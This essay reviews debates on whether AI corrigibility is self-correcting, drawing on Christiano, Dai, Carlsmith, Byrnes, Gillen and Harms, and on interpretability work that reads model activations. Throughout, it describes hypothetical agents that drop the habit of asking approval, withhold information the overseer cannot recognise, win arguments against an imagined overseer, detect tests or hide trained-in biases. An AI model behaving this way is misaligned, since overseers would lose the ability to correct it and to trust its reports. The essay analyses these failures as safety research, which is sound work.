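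Wentworth replied to ozziegooen by describing an AI that models everything, including people, as quantum fields. He made the case deliberately extreme and said it was not what he expected. Such an AI could pass an exam by simulating how the examiner would react to each possible answer, without using the concepts in the questions. It could hold a conversation by choosing the sounds that lead to its target outcome. ozziegooen asked why the lack of human concepts would matter if the AI did just as well without them. Wentworth answered that "just as well" refers to the goal as the AI represents it. If people ask it to improve a company in a way they would accept after long deliberation, the AI may have its own idea of what the company is and what counts as accepting.

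ozziegooen's answer was that the AI could predict what a person would say if asked whether something counts as the company. A further participant thought this would work while there was a real person whose answers the AI had to predict. It becomes doubtful once nobody is there to answer and "would she accept this?" is purely hypothetical. During training, the AI might have learned to predict the sound waves in a certain part of a room, which match the overseer's opinions for as long as she is sitting in it. Once she leaves, the same prediction is about an empty room. Nothing in the training data would have revealed the difference, and no test could compare the AI's answer with hers, because she never gives one.

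The other participant in this exchange considered it an ordinary failure to generalise, in an AI with an implausible amount of knowledge. A model trained on a great deal of English has a strong incentive to learn an accurate translation between its own concepts and English ones, and developers would notice if it did worse on new data. This argument seems right about a substitute such as sound waves in a room, which would lead to obvious nonsense, but it is less reassuring about one that goes wrong only where nobody can check.

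Self-correction has to work in exactly those places. The water agent has to judge what its overseer would think of P without her help, because she doesn't know that P exists.

One commenter distinguished a capable AI's ability to predict how people would rate an outcome in their own terms from its having highly rated outcomes as its goal. Intelligence tends to produce the ability, which helps with everything from answering questions to manipulation, but it doesn't produce the goal. Christiano can accept this, because his argument starts from an agent that already wants to do what the overseer prefers. But that starting point is harder to reach if "what the overseer prefers" is complicated to specify in the agent's ontology.

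The agent may also understand a human concept perfectly and find that it doesn't apply to the world very well. The same commenter compared this with a four-year-old's theory that governments do bad things because they have evil people in them, and that the remedy is to replace those people with good ones. An adult can understand the theory and still have no idea how to carry it out.

"In control" could turn out to be a concept of this sort. Suppose the overseer has to choose between two plans, and the agent can predict that she will choose whichever it describes first. It could toss a coin to set the order, but then the toss determines her choice. It could warn her about the effect, but it can also predict what she will choose after each possible warning. People who talk about leaving a decision to someone usually assume that whoever presents the options can't predict the choice so exactly.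 An agent that can predict it has to extend the concept to a case its users never had to consider, and more than one extension fits everything they have said.

Another commenter made this point about a thermostat. Its behaviour is equally consistent with trying to keep its sensor at 20 degrees and trying to keep the whole room at 20 degrees, so someone who wanted to help it would have to choose an interpretation. An objector replied that people, unlike thermostats, have goals that determine what they would want in other circumstances. This is true of many circumstances, and the overseer could settle others by thinking about them, but only if she could understand them.

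### Whether people can teach a concept they cannot spell out

Christiano hoped that agents would learn corrigibility from the people who supervised their reasoning. In *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Dai discusses whether those people could pass it on.

Dai compared people's sense of how to be helpful to a translator's skill. Much of that skill is stored in the connections in the translator's brain, and she can use it only by reading a whole sentence in context, just as people can use their sense of how to be helpful only on whole requests. Dai roughly described being corrigible as building a model of the user, working out from it what the request means, and then finding an action that balances the request against the user's values and, above all, keeps the user in control. Every step relies on background knowledge or judgment that people can't fully explain.

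This leads to a dilemma for iterated amplification. Splitting a task into small pieces loses most of this knowledge, but a large piece may contain something that manipulates the teacher, and the agent will then learn a corrupted idea of corrigibility from her. Dai considered letting the agent learn from outside sources instead, such as books, recordings and conversations with other people, and found the same dilemma.

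One participant suggested that AI researchers could spend a long time working out how to train people to notice ambiguities even in small pieces. Dai thought this would be as hard as writing a program to do it, with the people acting as "human transistors". Christiano replied that amplification would still be useful, because it could turn a program that was far too slow into a competitive one, and because even people who see only small inputs can do much more than hand-written code.

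Christiano's main answer was to require less at the start. He was not optimistic about finding a core of reasoning that was already good at modelling the user and noticing ambiguity, but he hoped to find one that never works against the user's control and becomes more competent, including at those tasks, as amplification goes on. The loss Dai described would then be a lack of competence, which the agent could make up later. Christiano called Dai's argument a reasonable but not decisive objection to his own best guess about how amplification could work.

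This answer depends on what it means to try to do what someone wants. Suppose an AI harms conscious beings that it is simulating, because it hasn't realised that its user would object. Dai first thought that such an AI is trying to do something the user doesn't want. Christiano said it could still be trying to do what she wants in the *de dicto* sense, where its aim is "whatever she wants", but be wrong about what that is. An agent can have this aim while knowing very little about her, which is why Christiano thinks a rough starting point is enough.

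But the agent still has to understand "whatever she wants" correctly. If it takes this to mean whatever she will say yes to, it has no reason to only learn her opinions when it could also change them. The *de dicto* reading reduces what has to be translated from all of a person's values to a few concepts, such as wanting, being misled and being in control. The agent can correct other mistakes by asking what she wants, but it can't easily correct a mistaken idea of wanting this way, because it would interpret her answer using the same idea.

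Alex Zhu made a related argument in the discussion. An assistant has to know which actions are important enough to check with its user, and Zhu thought it could generalise this knowledge well only by sharing the user's internal representations. An assistant with a very different brain could learn these only if it was much smarter than the user, who then couldn't safely trust it. Zhu compared this to a founder handing a company to a chief executive with different tastes. Christiano disagreed with several steps. He said that failing to notice that a decision is morally important may destroy a great deal of value but isn't incorrigible, and that an assistant could generalise well without sharing someone's representations. He also saw no clear reason why an AI of about human ability would be worse than people at modelling other people. He thought this ability would depend mostly on the model's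 size and how it used its capacity.

In this exchange, Dai and Christiano discovered that they had been using "corrigibility" differently. Dai had understood the 2017 essay to require that an AI model the user at least nearly as well as a human can. Christiano had meant that the AI helps to the best of its abilities, whatever those are. When Dai offered to publish a correction and asked what the word meant, Christiano said he didn't have a simple definition. That doesn't make corrigibility an unnatural concept, since people agree about what counts as a chair without being able to define one. But an AI would also have to learn the concept from examples, and two specialists with the same kind of brain had generalised differently from the same list.

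### How much mismatch an agent can tolerate

Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out that developers first train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, so the models need to understand concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before anyone trains them to be honest or helpful. Humans, by contrast, had no concept of genetic fitness until recently, so evolution could not have given it to them as a goal. If Carlsmith is right, overseers may not have to convey their whole sense of helpfulness through small tasks, which was Dai's worry. Carlsmith grants that an AI can know what honesty is without being motivated by it, but he thinks that having the concept early makes it more likely to end up in the AI's motives.

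Carlsmith also questions whether the agent's concepts have to match people's closely. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which leads to honest behaviour throughout training but differs from honesty in some other cases. The AI may still behave honestly in the unfamiliar cases that actually come up. Two people with slightly different ideas of honesty will disagree about some outlandish hypothetical cases, but one can often trust both of them. Similarly, image classifiers recognise cats differently from people and misidentify some doctored pictures that would fool no person, but they are reliable enough for many uses.

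Carlsmith argues that how exact an agent's concept needs to be depends on how the agent uses it. Recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs requires a less exact concept of a cat than producing the most catlike image possible, because searching for the highest-scoring image finds the places where the concept is wrong. An AI with a slightly wrong concept of a good future, and the power to bring that future about, has the same problem as the image producer. Carlsmith thinks corrigibility can be more like recognising cats, with the agent using honesty as a filter to reject some options and choosing among the rest on other grounds. He says he has seen no argument that a small error in such a filter would probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power.

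A filter can still fail if the agent's other goals give it a reason to search for actions that pass. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the actions the overseer would call dishonest get past the agent's test. If the agent considers dishonest actions only occasionally, it will reject nearly all of them. But if dishonesty would help it reach some other goal, and it considers 10,000 dishonest plans, about ten will pass, and it can choose the best of those. Carlsmith regards this as perhaps the main difficulty for corrigible agents that pursue long-term goals. It arises even for agents with fully human concepts, since human concepts have gaps too.

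He also mentions that a concept may stop working when the agent's ontology changes. If the agent's idea of lying rests on the equivalent of Newtonian mechanics and the agent starts to think in the equivalent of quantum mechanics, the idea may no longer apply to the world in the same way. This is the ontological crisis de Blanc described, here affecting a concept the agent is supposed to use to restrain itself.

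The comparison with cats is too favourable when the overseer can't read the agent's concepts. People can look at a photograph and say whether the classifier was right, so its errors need not depend on what people can check. But schmonesty could mean never saying anything that the overseer could find out to be false. It would then agree with honesty in every case that she can label correctly, and might differ from it in all the others. Carlsmith assumes that developers have accurately evaluated the agent's behaviour in training, which this overseer can't always do. He also accepts that alien motives make an AI's behaviour harder to predict, and he thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on AIs smarter than people to keep such motives in check.

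Carlsmith asks only that the agent follow instructions and reject options such as resisting shutdown. Like Hudson's transformation, this requirement fits Harms's version of the basin better than Christiano's, because a rule that only excludes actions gives the agent no reason to look for its own mistakes about the overseer.

### Consulting an imagined overseer

An act-based agent can't ask a real person about every plan, so it needs a learned substitute for her. Byrnes asks what happens when the substitute and the person would judge a plan differently. He has no solution, but he thinks human pride shows that relying on such a substitute can work in at least one kind of mind.

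In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, so Alex is proud of being honest. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval and could perhaps get it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. Hugh would be pleased if the trick worked. But Alex considers the plan now, and the Hugh he imagines is appalled by it. An agent that worked this way would judge a plan to brainwash its overseer by what she thinks of brainwashing before the plan has affected her.

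Unlike the real Hugh, the imagined one knows everything Alex knows, including that there is a trick, so Alex is applying Hugh's standards to the facts as Alex understands them. Self-correction likewise requires the agent to imagine an overseer who knows what the agent knows, because one who knew only what the real overseer knows would not object to P.

Byrnes had observed that an overseer can't evaluate a plan in concepts she lacks, and neither can an imitation of her. In the discussion of his essay, he suggested that a role model can still guide conduct in a field the role model knows nothing about. A string theorist may try to work in a way that Jesus or a cartoon character would approve of, though neither could judge a paper on string theory. Similarly, an imagined overseer may have no opinion of P but still object strongly to an agent that notices something important and keeps it to itself.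 The agent would need to share only her concepts of conduct, such as concealing, warning and asking first. However, these are among the reflective concepts for which Yudkowsky expects the worst mismatch, and Alex has an advantage over the agent in having a human brain and a human upbringing.

A commenter asked Byrnes what would keep the imagined person accurate, since there seemed to be no feedback to correct it if its approval drifted away from what was actually good. Byrnes replied that he was trying to understand how brains do this and was not yet proposing a design. A living Hugh can supply some of this feedback. If Alex thinks that leaving out an awkward fact is honest enough, Hugh can tell him otherwise when he finds out. The water overseer can also complain that a report confused her or that she should have heard about a burst main sooner, and the agent can revise its idea of keeping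 her informed. But she can complain only about omissions she discovers. If the agent stays silent about P because its imagined overseer doesn't mind, the real overseer will never find out and so can't object.

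## Whether correction reaches faults that have not yet shown

An overseer might understand every concept her agent uses and still fail to correct it, because its worst fault has not yet had any effect. In *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (December 2025), Jeremy Gillen argued that the basin argument fails in such cases. Developers who test an agent and patch whatever goes wrong will soon remove the faults they can detect. Further testing then reveals nothing new, but the faults that appear only under new conditions remain. He directs this objection at Harms's version of the argument as well as Christiano's.

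### A ship tested on a lake

Gillen compares the developers to shipbuilders who can test a new kind of cargo ship only on a lake, but have to tell the customer that it will survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear. The first versions leak or react badly to certain loads, and the builders see and fix these problems. Most of the work remains after a ship passes every lake test, because fixing only the problems that appeared there won't make it strong enough for the ocean. The builders must still estimate how hard ocean waves can hit, work out how strong each part needs to be, and allow for salt, sea life, small collisions and crew mistakes.

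The lake stands for tests on an agent that has little control over its situation, has learned little since training and hasn't thought about how to improve itself. The storm stands for the same agent after it has helped run ten large research projects, redesigned parts of itself with the engineers' approval, learned to avoid its common mistakes and thought hard about why it does what it does. Gillen expects these changes to bring out goals that nobody intended.

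One reader replied that engineers can reproduce some ocean conditions at the lake. They can damage the paint on a bolted joint, leave it in warm seawater for a month to produce ten years' worth of rust, and then measure the force needed to break it. This works for ships because engineers already know that rust weakens bolts and that warmth speeds up rusting. Gillen argues that nobody has comparable knowledge of how an agent's goals change as it learns and reflects.

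### Two faults that would pass the tests

Gillen takes his examples from human psychology, though he thinks one could find similar faults using any detailed theory of how minds work. In one example, a habit keeps a child's behaviour looking good to her parents until she examines the habit and decides she doesn't endorse it. Suppose the water agent asks for approval before every large change, but only out of habit. It asks every time during testing. A year later, while looking for ways to work faster, it notices that waiting for approval takes four hours a week and stops asking.

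His other example is an agent that seeks the approval of an overseer it imagines, as Alex did with Hugh. If the imagined overseer doesn't become more detailed as the agent becomes more intelligent, the agent will find it easier to make excuses to her and win arguments against her. The agent might also consult her only when it thinks she knows more than it does, in which case it will eventually stop consulting her. Extra detail doesn't necessarily help, because an agent that knows her blind spots can avoid whatever she would notice and still do things she would reject on reflection.

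These faults require both a flaw that training failed to rule out and a change of conditions that exposes it. Gillen thinks training would probably have removed the flaw if it had been exposed earlier.

Harms hopes that training will produce corrigibility because it is a simple idea, at least compared with human values. When Shapira raised this hope with both men on his podcast, in *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Gillen replied that what people find simple doesn't matter unless it is also simple for the training process to produce. Of all the mechanisms that fit the training data, a corrigible mind would have to be the simplest by that measure.

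### Removing the symptom and keeping the cause

The easiest way to stop a machine-learning system from misbehaving is to train it against examples of the bad behaviour. The behaviour goes away, but developers don't know whether they removed its cause or taught the system to pass their tests. Harms told Shapira that adding these examples might reduce the underlying fault and might also make it harder to see.

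Suppose a patch is equally likely to fix a fault or to hide it from every test the developers can run. After 1,000 clean tests the odds are still even, because the agent would pass in either case. If an agent with the hidden fault still failed one test in a hundred, 1,000 clean tests would cut the chance that the fault remains to about 1 in 23,000. More testing can therefore provide strong evidence that a fault is gone, but only if the tests can trigger that fault.

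Gillen doubts that developers could find the cause in the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that many language models write out before they answer. This is partly because an agent usually doesn't know that a habit is holding it back until it has identified the habit, which is the first step toward dropping it, so the written reasoning would contain no earlier sign. He also points out that language models already plan ahead while producing a single word, so a future agent may be able to consider the consequences of writing a thought down.

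He expects developers to see a few ambiguous signs of trouble and retrain the agent until the signs disappear. They will then trust it more and give it more freedom. But they will only have found training that produces reassuring reasoning, which many agents that aren't corrigible could also produce.

It might also help to go through the new conditions slowly, testing and retraining the agent throughout. Gillen thinks this fails for similar reasons. An agent that is better at research than people and discovers it would rather not be corrigible can probably tell when it is being tested.

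Gillen accepts that every fault the developers fix improves their chances a little, but he expects the benefit to run out quickly. He estimates the remaining risk by imagining changes to an agent's design that would pass every test but cause trouble later, and guessing how likely each one is. He concludes that the gradual approach is "near guaranteed to fail".

That conclusion is much stronger than the ship comparison supports. The comparison shows that tests are not enough without some theory of what they don't cover, but it doesn't show how many hidden faults an agent will have. For that, readers have to rely on Gillen's own exercise, and he leaves out its technical details. He admits that someone looking for flaws may come up with very implausible ones, though he thinks people can also miss real ones by focusing on how a design is supposed to work.

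### Where hidden faults meet unreadable concepts

Gillen's problem differs from that of unreadable concepts, where the agent knows something the overseer can't understand. For example, an agent's habit of asking permission may lapse next year. The overseer would understand this if someone told her, but nobody can, because the agent doesn't know it either. Even a perfect translation of everything the agent believes would leave it out.

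In the toy model with readable error R and unreadable error U, a hidden fault adds to neither during testing. Once it shows, it adds to one or the other. If it adds to R, the overseer can fix it like any other readable fault, unless the fault has made the agent unwilling to be fixed.

The two problems occur together when a new concept both creates a fault and conceals it. Suppose the water agent reliably tells its overseer about any change that its imagined version of her would want to hear about. As long as it thinks in terms of valves, pumps and pressures, this covers everything it does. Then it learns to track the pattern P. It can now adjust P, but the imagined overseer has no opinion about P, so the agent starts letting P rise without telling the real one.

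Tests before that day could not have exposed the omission, since the agent had no P to leave out. Later inspections don't expose it either, because she can't recognise P. With the lapsed habit, she would at least have had some time between when the agent stopped asking and when something went wrong.

### What Harms changed his mind about

In November 2025, Harms withdrew parts of his 2024 proposal after conversations with Gillen and others. He still thinks corrigibility is the least dangerous goal to give a very powerful AI if a developer insists on building one, although he would prefer that nobody build one yet.

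One of the parts he withdrew was a formula for the power a person has over what happens, which he had hoped a corrigible agent could maximise. Draw two sets of values, v and v′, at random. In a simplified version,

power = the average of v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′)),

where f(x, y) is the world that the agent brings about for someone who has values x but acts as if she had values y, and v(…) is how good that world is according to v. Harms thought an agent would get the highest score by giving people what their actions asked for. With made-up figures, a world arranged to suit v is worth 10 and one arranged to suit somebody else is worth 2, so obedience scores 8.

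But the agent could obey people only when their actions don't match their values, and ruin the world when they do. If a ruined world is worth −10 by almost anyone's values, this policy scores 10 − (−10) = 20. Since people's actions usually match their values, the agent would ruin the world. Harms noticed the error the following year, and none of the researchers who had read his work seems to have noticed it earlier. The error is a small example of Gillen's problem, because it is easy to explain once found but nobody's checks had caught it.

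Harms also came to think that the picture of a basin hides how brittle the process is. The basin arranges possible agents by how corrigible they are, but developers have to deal with how much of an agent they would need to change to turn it into another. Harms imagines that neural networks can come close to perfect corrigibility but never reach it. The best network would then seem to be almost at the bottom of the basin, yet to go further its developers would have to abandon it and build an almost entirely new kind of mind.

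As he explained to Shapira, the ball doesn't roll down by itself. People have to move it by changing the agent, and nothing guarantees that each change will be a small step. An agent's behaviour can change abruptly even when training reduces its measured error smoothly, as when a model suddenly becomes able to multiply three-digit numbers.

One reader didn't think this was a strong objection, because developers who make a big change only have to be careful to land in the basin again, and they may not need big changes. Another asked how developers could tell whether they had landed in it. The first reader suggested some ways to get in but was unsure the agent would stay, since ordinary training may reward slightly flattering behaviour more than corrigible behaviour and so push the agent out.

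### Whether the agent could give a warning

Harms still sees an advantage in aiming for corrigibility, even if developers narrowly miss. If they instead tried to build an agent that only wants to switch itself off and got it slightly wrong, it might switch itself off harmlessly, but it wouldn't help them get closer to what they intended. A slightly flawed corrigible agent might work out which inputs would make it misbehave, give its developers the list and suggest that they fix the problem. The developers would then learn about some faults before the agent had misbehaved because of them.

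Gillen doesn't expect this to help much with the most important changes in conditions, because the agent, like the researchers, has to guess what it will be like afterwards. In the comments under *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a reader argued that an agent just entering the new conditions no longer has to guess and may still want to help, so it could notice that something is going wrong and say so.

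Gillen agreed that this could happen, but thought most of his examples were more abrupt. People who notice that they don't endorse a habit, for instance, usually notice it all at once. He made an exception for the agent that consults its overseer only when she knows more than it does. Its view of how much she knows could change gradually, and it might feel obliged to tell her.

The reader replied that people often keep a habit long after they stop endorsing it, and that people who lose their religious faith tend to do so in stages and may suspect for some time that they are about to change their minds. Gillen accepted the comparison, likening developers to a pastor who tries to catch the doubts early, and agreed that this sometimes works. He added that each stage can consist of a slow build-up that the person doesn't acknowledge, followed by a crisis. An AI that does AI research would also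 have more ways to change itself than a person has, and more at stake. By the end he no longer wanted to claim a strict dilemma, only that the change from one state to the other can happen in many ways and is hard to catch, even for the one changing.

This is the most promising reply to Gillen, and it may even work for unreadable concepts. The water agent couldn't explain P when it first learned it, but it could report that its choices had begun to depend on something the overseer has no word for. For this to work, the agent would have to want her to know, and she would have to respond well. If she trains the agent until the reports stop, she leaves their cause in place, like a pastor who answers each doubt without addressing the reason for it.

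Another commenter expected the agent to do more of the correcting itself as it got smarter, because a big enough surprise would make it look for explanations it hadn't considered. Gillen accepted that some almost-aligned agents would correct themselves this way, but was more worried about errors that an agent would keep after reflecting on them. Mistaking "what she wants" for "what she will say yes to" would be such an error.

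### Correction without a meter

Steven Byrnes had raised a related difficulty in 2020. Developers who train a system to reduce a measured error can be fairly sure that the error will fall, so with a perfect measure of corrigibility they could train an agent to become corrigible and stay that way. But corrigibility depends on motives, and a deceptive agent can get the same score as a corrigible one by taking the same actions. Without a perfect measure, the agent has to monitor itself. It must understand what corrigibility is, want to be corrigible, and know itself well enough to prevent drift.

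Byrnes thought this was fragile because anything the agent learns might weaken its monitoring, its desire to be corrigible or its idea of what corrigibility means. In his example, an agent that tries to adopt its supervisor's attitudes reads about psychology and realises how much she loves her best friend. It then reads a book on consciousness and concludes that a small copy of the friend exists in the supervisor's mind. It comes to care about the friend for her own sake, and decides to obey the supervisor unless she tries to hurt the friend. The exception may never matter, but the agent is no longer corrigible and would resist having the exception removed. Byrnes called this a made-up story about a humanlike agent, and said he told it because the case for the basin seemed to rest on such a story too.

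His more general argument was that an agent can drift in perhaps a million directions, and something has to pull it back in each. If each pull had an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance that all of them would hold is only about 37 per cent. A critic replied that the pulls need not be independent, since they can all work for the same reason. Most ways of handling a glass would break it, yet the glasses in a house mostly survive because the people who use them know what they are doing. Likewise, the critic argued, an intelligent agent that wants to stay corrigible would avoid changes that would make it less so.

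This answers the calculation, but it assumes the agent can tell which changes are harmful before it makes them. Byrnes pointed out that nobody knows what a new idea will do to their goals until they have it, and by then they may not want the old goals back. He wanted to still care about reducing suffering ten years later but had no idea how to guarantee it.

Another participant compared a corrigible agent to a space probe that its operators can reach only by radio. If the probe listens for messages and reprograms itself when it receives the right one, the operators can fix almost anything, including the programming language in which it takes instructions. The basin is therefore broad, and the operators' own preferences pull the probe back toward the middle. An awkward language would make it hard for them to guide the probe back. The basin lasts only as long as the probe can understand their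 messages. If they upload software that doesn't work, the probe will not respond to any later signal, however good its other systems are.

Byrnes agreed that most shortcomings could be fixed this way, but thought some could not, including the exception for the friend. The comparison also depends on the operators being able to read what the probe sends back. If the probe reported quantities they had never heard of, they might have perfect radio contact and still not know what to change.

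### Designs that people can read

Gillen sees one way for the gradual approach to end well. At some point the engineers, or the AI agents working with them, would realise that they aren't nearly good enough at finding and fixing faults. They would then push for a pause in development and for research into designs that people can read.

At a minimum, Gillen would want developers to be able to read an agent's beliefs and desires, and to know enough about its structure to verify that these are its real ones. It would also help to be able to tell its beliefs about the world from its rules of thumb, and to understand when and why it will replace a rule of thumb as it learns. Developers could then study how much evidence the agent needs before it rewrites part of itself, how its values shift with experience, and whether long reflection would remove its safeguards. Gillen thinks this work would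 be hard but possible, because developers could learn something about the whole agent from small experiments on its parts, much as builders can test a ship's components one by one.

Such a design would probably deal with the water agent's habit of asking for approval, because the developers could see that the agent didn't value approval and predict that it would stop asking. P is harder, because the overseer could find the agent's beliefs about P and still need the intended translation, c, that ELK researchers are looking for. People can therefore meet Gillen's condition for success only if they can translate the agent's concepts into their own.

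Gillen would rule out large language models as a route to safe AI of this power, because they mix beliefs, rules of thumb, goals and algorithms that developers need to see separately. One commenter agreed about the need to read an agent's beliefs and desires, and asked why Gillen thought people weren't already working on it.

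## How well people can read the concepts of current AI systems

An overseer may be unable to follow an AI system's reasoning because the system uses a concept she lacks, or because it uses familiar concepts but doesn't show her its reasoning. Suppose the water agent works out that pump 6 is wearing out and lightens its load without telling anyone. A tool that translated the agent's internal activity into the words "pump 6 is wearing out" would give the engineers what they needed. For P, the same tool might produce "unusual pressure pattern", which is true but wouldn't help them much.

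Most of the evidence from existing systems concerns reasoning that a system doesn't show. The best evidence about concepts people lack comes from chess.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it was free to form concepts that no player had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for such concepts and tried to teach them to four top grandmasters. (The journal PNAS published the study in 2025.)

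The researchers treated a concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations, the numbers its network computes while choosing a move. AlphaZero explores many continuations before it moves. The researchers searched for directions along which the positions in its preferred line scored higher than those in the lines it rejected. Their method doesn't require anyone to name a concept or label examples of it.

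They kept only the concepts that passed two tests. First, a less trained version of AlphaZero had to choose better moves after learning from examples of the concept, which showed that the concept could be taught by example. Second, patterns from AlphaZero's own games had to account for the concept better than patterns from human games did, which suggested that the concept was new to people.

The four grandmasters first tried to solve positions that illustrated a concept. They then studied similar positions along with the lines AlphaZero chose, and finally tried new ones. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

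The study tested only four players. If each had been as likely to get worse as to improve, all four would still have improved one time in sixteen. Practice or a slightly easier set of positions could also have raised their scores. The study also used positions chosen to show the concept clearly, whereas in a game the players would have to notice for themselves that it applied.

The hope for a stronger overseer depends on the assumption that people can learn what a machine has learned. This experiment tests that assumption and supports it for some concepts. Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero may know things that humans don't yet know but could still understand. The claim that humans could understand them goes further than the evidence, because Schut and colleagues had already discarded every concept that a weaker network couldn't learn from examples.

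Learning is also easier in chess than it would be for the water overseer. A grandmaster has thousands of related concepts to build on, and AlphaZero's results are a good reason to take its moves seriously even when they look odd. The overseer has no such reason to study P, but she could use the same method. If engineers compared the pumping schedules their agent chose with those it rejected, they might find a direction that corresponded to P. They could then collect and study the readings in which it was high, before anyone knew what P meant.

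### The case for new words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people will need new words for what machines know. They see understanding AI as a communication problem because people and machines have different concepts. Some new words would name machine concepts that people need to learn, and others would name human concepts that people want to teach to machines. A useful word must be general enough to apply in many situations but specific enough to convey something precise.

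Researchers gave a language model one new word for the length of its answers and another for their variety. The first word let users control how long the answers were, and the second made the answers more varied.

These experiments test whether people can convey their own concepts to a machine. People already know what a long answer is, so they didn't have to learn anything from the model. The chess study tested whether people can learn a machine's concepts, but it taught the grandmasters using examples without verbal explanations.

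If the overseer had a word for P, she could ask how high P was yesterday or tell the agent to keep it low. She would still need to find out what P does, because she couldn't tell from the word alone whether a high value is dangerous.

### Turning activations into text

Other researchers train language models to describe activations in ordinary English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions about another model's activations, which they receive as input. In one demonstration, the model under study was playing Taboo and had to get a user to guess the word "tree" without saying it. The oracle revealed the secret word and what the model was trying to do. Oracles trained on a narrow range of tasks often did well on quite different ones, and more varied training improved them further.

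To train an oracle, researchers need questions whose answers they know, so they face the same difficulty that the ELK report describes for training a reporter. The oracle may also learn to answer in an unintended way. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that an oracle can reconstruct the surrounding text from an activation and answer from that text alone. Its answers would then resemble a human simulator's, because they would reflect only what a reader could infer from the text and miss anything else the model had worked out.

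A newer method does without known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h and writes a short description z. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that make the squared error

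‖h − AR(z)‖²

small, where AR(z) is the activation that the reconstructor produces. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* gives the reason for this design. Researchers don't know what an activation means, so they can't check a description directly, but they can check whether it contains enough information to rebuild the activation.

A score of 0 means the description helps no more than guessing the average activation, and a score of 1 means perfect reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries written by another model, which brought the score to about 0.3 or 0.4. Further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

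A high score doesn't guarantee that the description is readable English, since the two copies could develop a private code. To check for one, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. But in some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while the score went up.

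The garbled runs show that the most informative description need not be one people can understand. Starting the verbaliser from summaries keeps its text readable, but it also means the verbaliser begins with concepts that already have names. The summaries came from a model instructed to imagine what a language model would be thinking about as it read a passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this introduces unknown biases.

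The score may also reward the verbaliser very little for mentioning P. Suppose P accounts for 1 per cent of the variation in the water agent's activations. Leaving it out would lower the score by about 0.01, and using the space to describe something common in more detail might raise it by more. At a score of 0.7, the description leaves 30 per cent of the variation unexplained, and the score doesn't show whether that part matters.

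### How often the descriptions are right

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions' accuracy with five kinds of question whose answers they knew from the test setup. For all three Claude models they studied, the descriptions became more informative during training, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the score for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83 to 86 per cent. A model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results show that training improves the descriptions, but not that the method finds anything a reader of that text would miss.

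The descriptions also contain many false statements, and further training didn't make these rarer. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser's description included the name of a chronicle that wasn't in the passage. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring words was more likely to be true. The reconstructor also provides a weak check, because deleting a true claim usually worsens the reconstruction more than deleting a false one.

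These patterns come from claims about the text, which anyone can read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have to assume that similar patterns hold for claims about what the model is thinking, where mistakes are much harder to catch.

Other evidence sometimes settles whether a description is accurate. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that it had classified the user as a native Russian speaker well before it began its reply, and in one case before the user had written anything that pointed to Russia. This led the researchers to suspect the training data, where they found English translations of foreign-language questions paired with answers in the original language. The method revealed something nobody had thought to ask about, and people understood it at once.

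### Where people cannot check the answer

Researchers can't directly check whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore varied the circumstances in ways that should strengthen or weaken that belief, and checked whether the descriptions changed accordingly.

The researchers took 50 words at random from each of the model's responses and counted the response as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions indicated that the model thought it was in a test. They counted 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions as test-aware, and both were about designing tests. In 10 of 16 sets of test questions, more than 5 per cent of responses were test-aware, and in 7 of those 10 sets the model never mentioned a test in writing. When the researchers strengthened or weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, the descriptions changed to match. Making eleven sets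 of questions more realistic either lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged.

The percentages are a poor measure of how strongly a model believes it is in a test. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, sampling 50 descriptions per response would wrongly flag about 5 per cent of responses. Sampling can also miss a thought that shows up rarely. If it appears at 20 words in a response of 5,000, a sample of 50 has about an 18 per cent chance of including one of those words. This may be why, in one scenario, the method found less awareness than the model had expressed in writing. Checking every activation would take a lot of computation, because the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) for each one.

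This is good evidence that the descriptions can reveal a belief that the model doesn't write down. The experiment only works because the researchers know what a test is and what would make someone suspect one. They couldn't have designed a similar experiment for P without already understanding a good deal about P.

A second experiment used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained on documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The researchers had also trained the model to act on 47 of these biases and conceal that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an AI auditor to find the cause of the model's odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes. With the verbaliser, the auditor could identify the cause without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders,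 an older tool that splits activations into many learned components, revealed individual habits but not what connected them.

The result depends on which layer of the network the verbaliser is trained on. One trained on a later layer mentioned particular biases but never reward models. The verbaliser had also started as a copy of the model it described, so it had already learned about the Oxford study. Developers could have this advantage in practice, but it means the verbaliser only had to put into words something both copies had learned from English documents.

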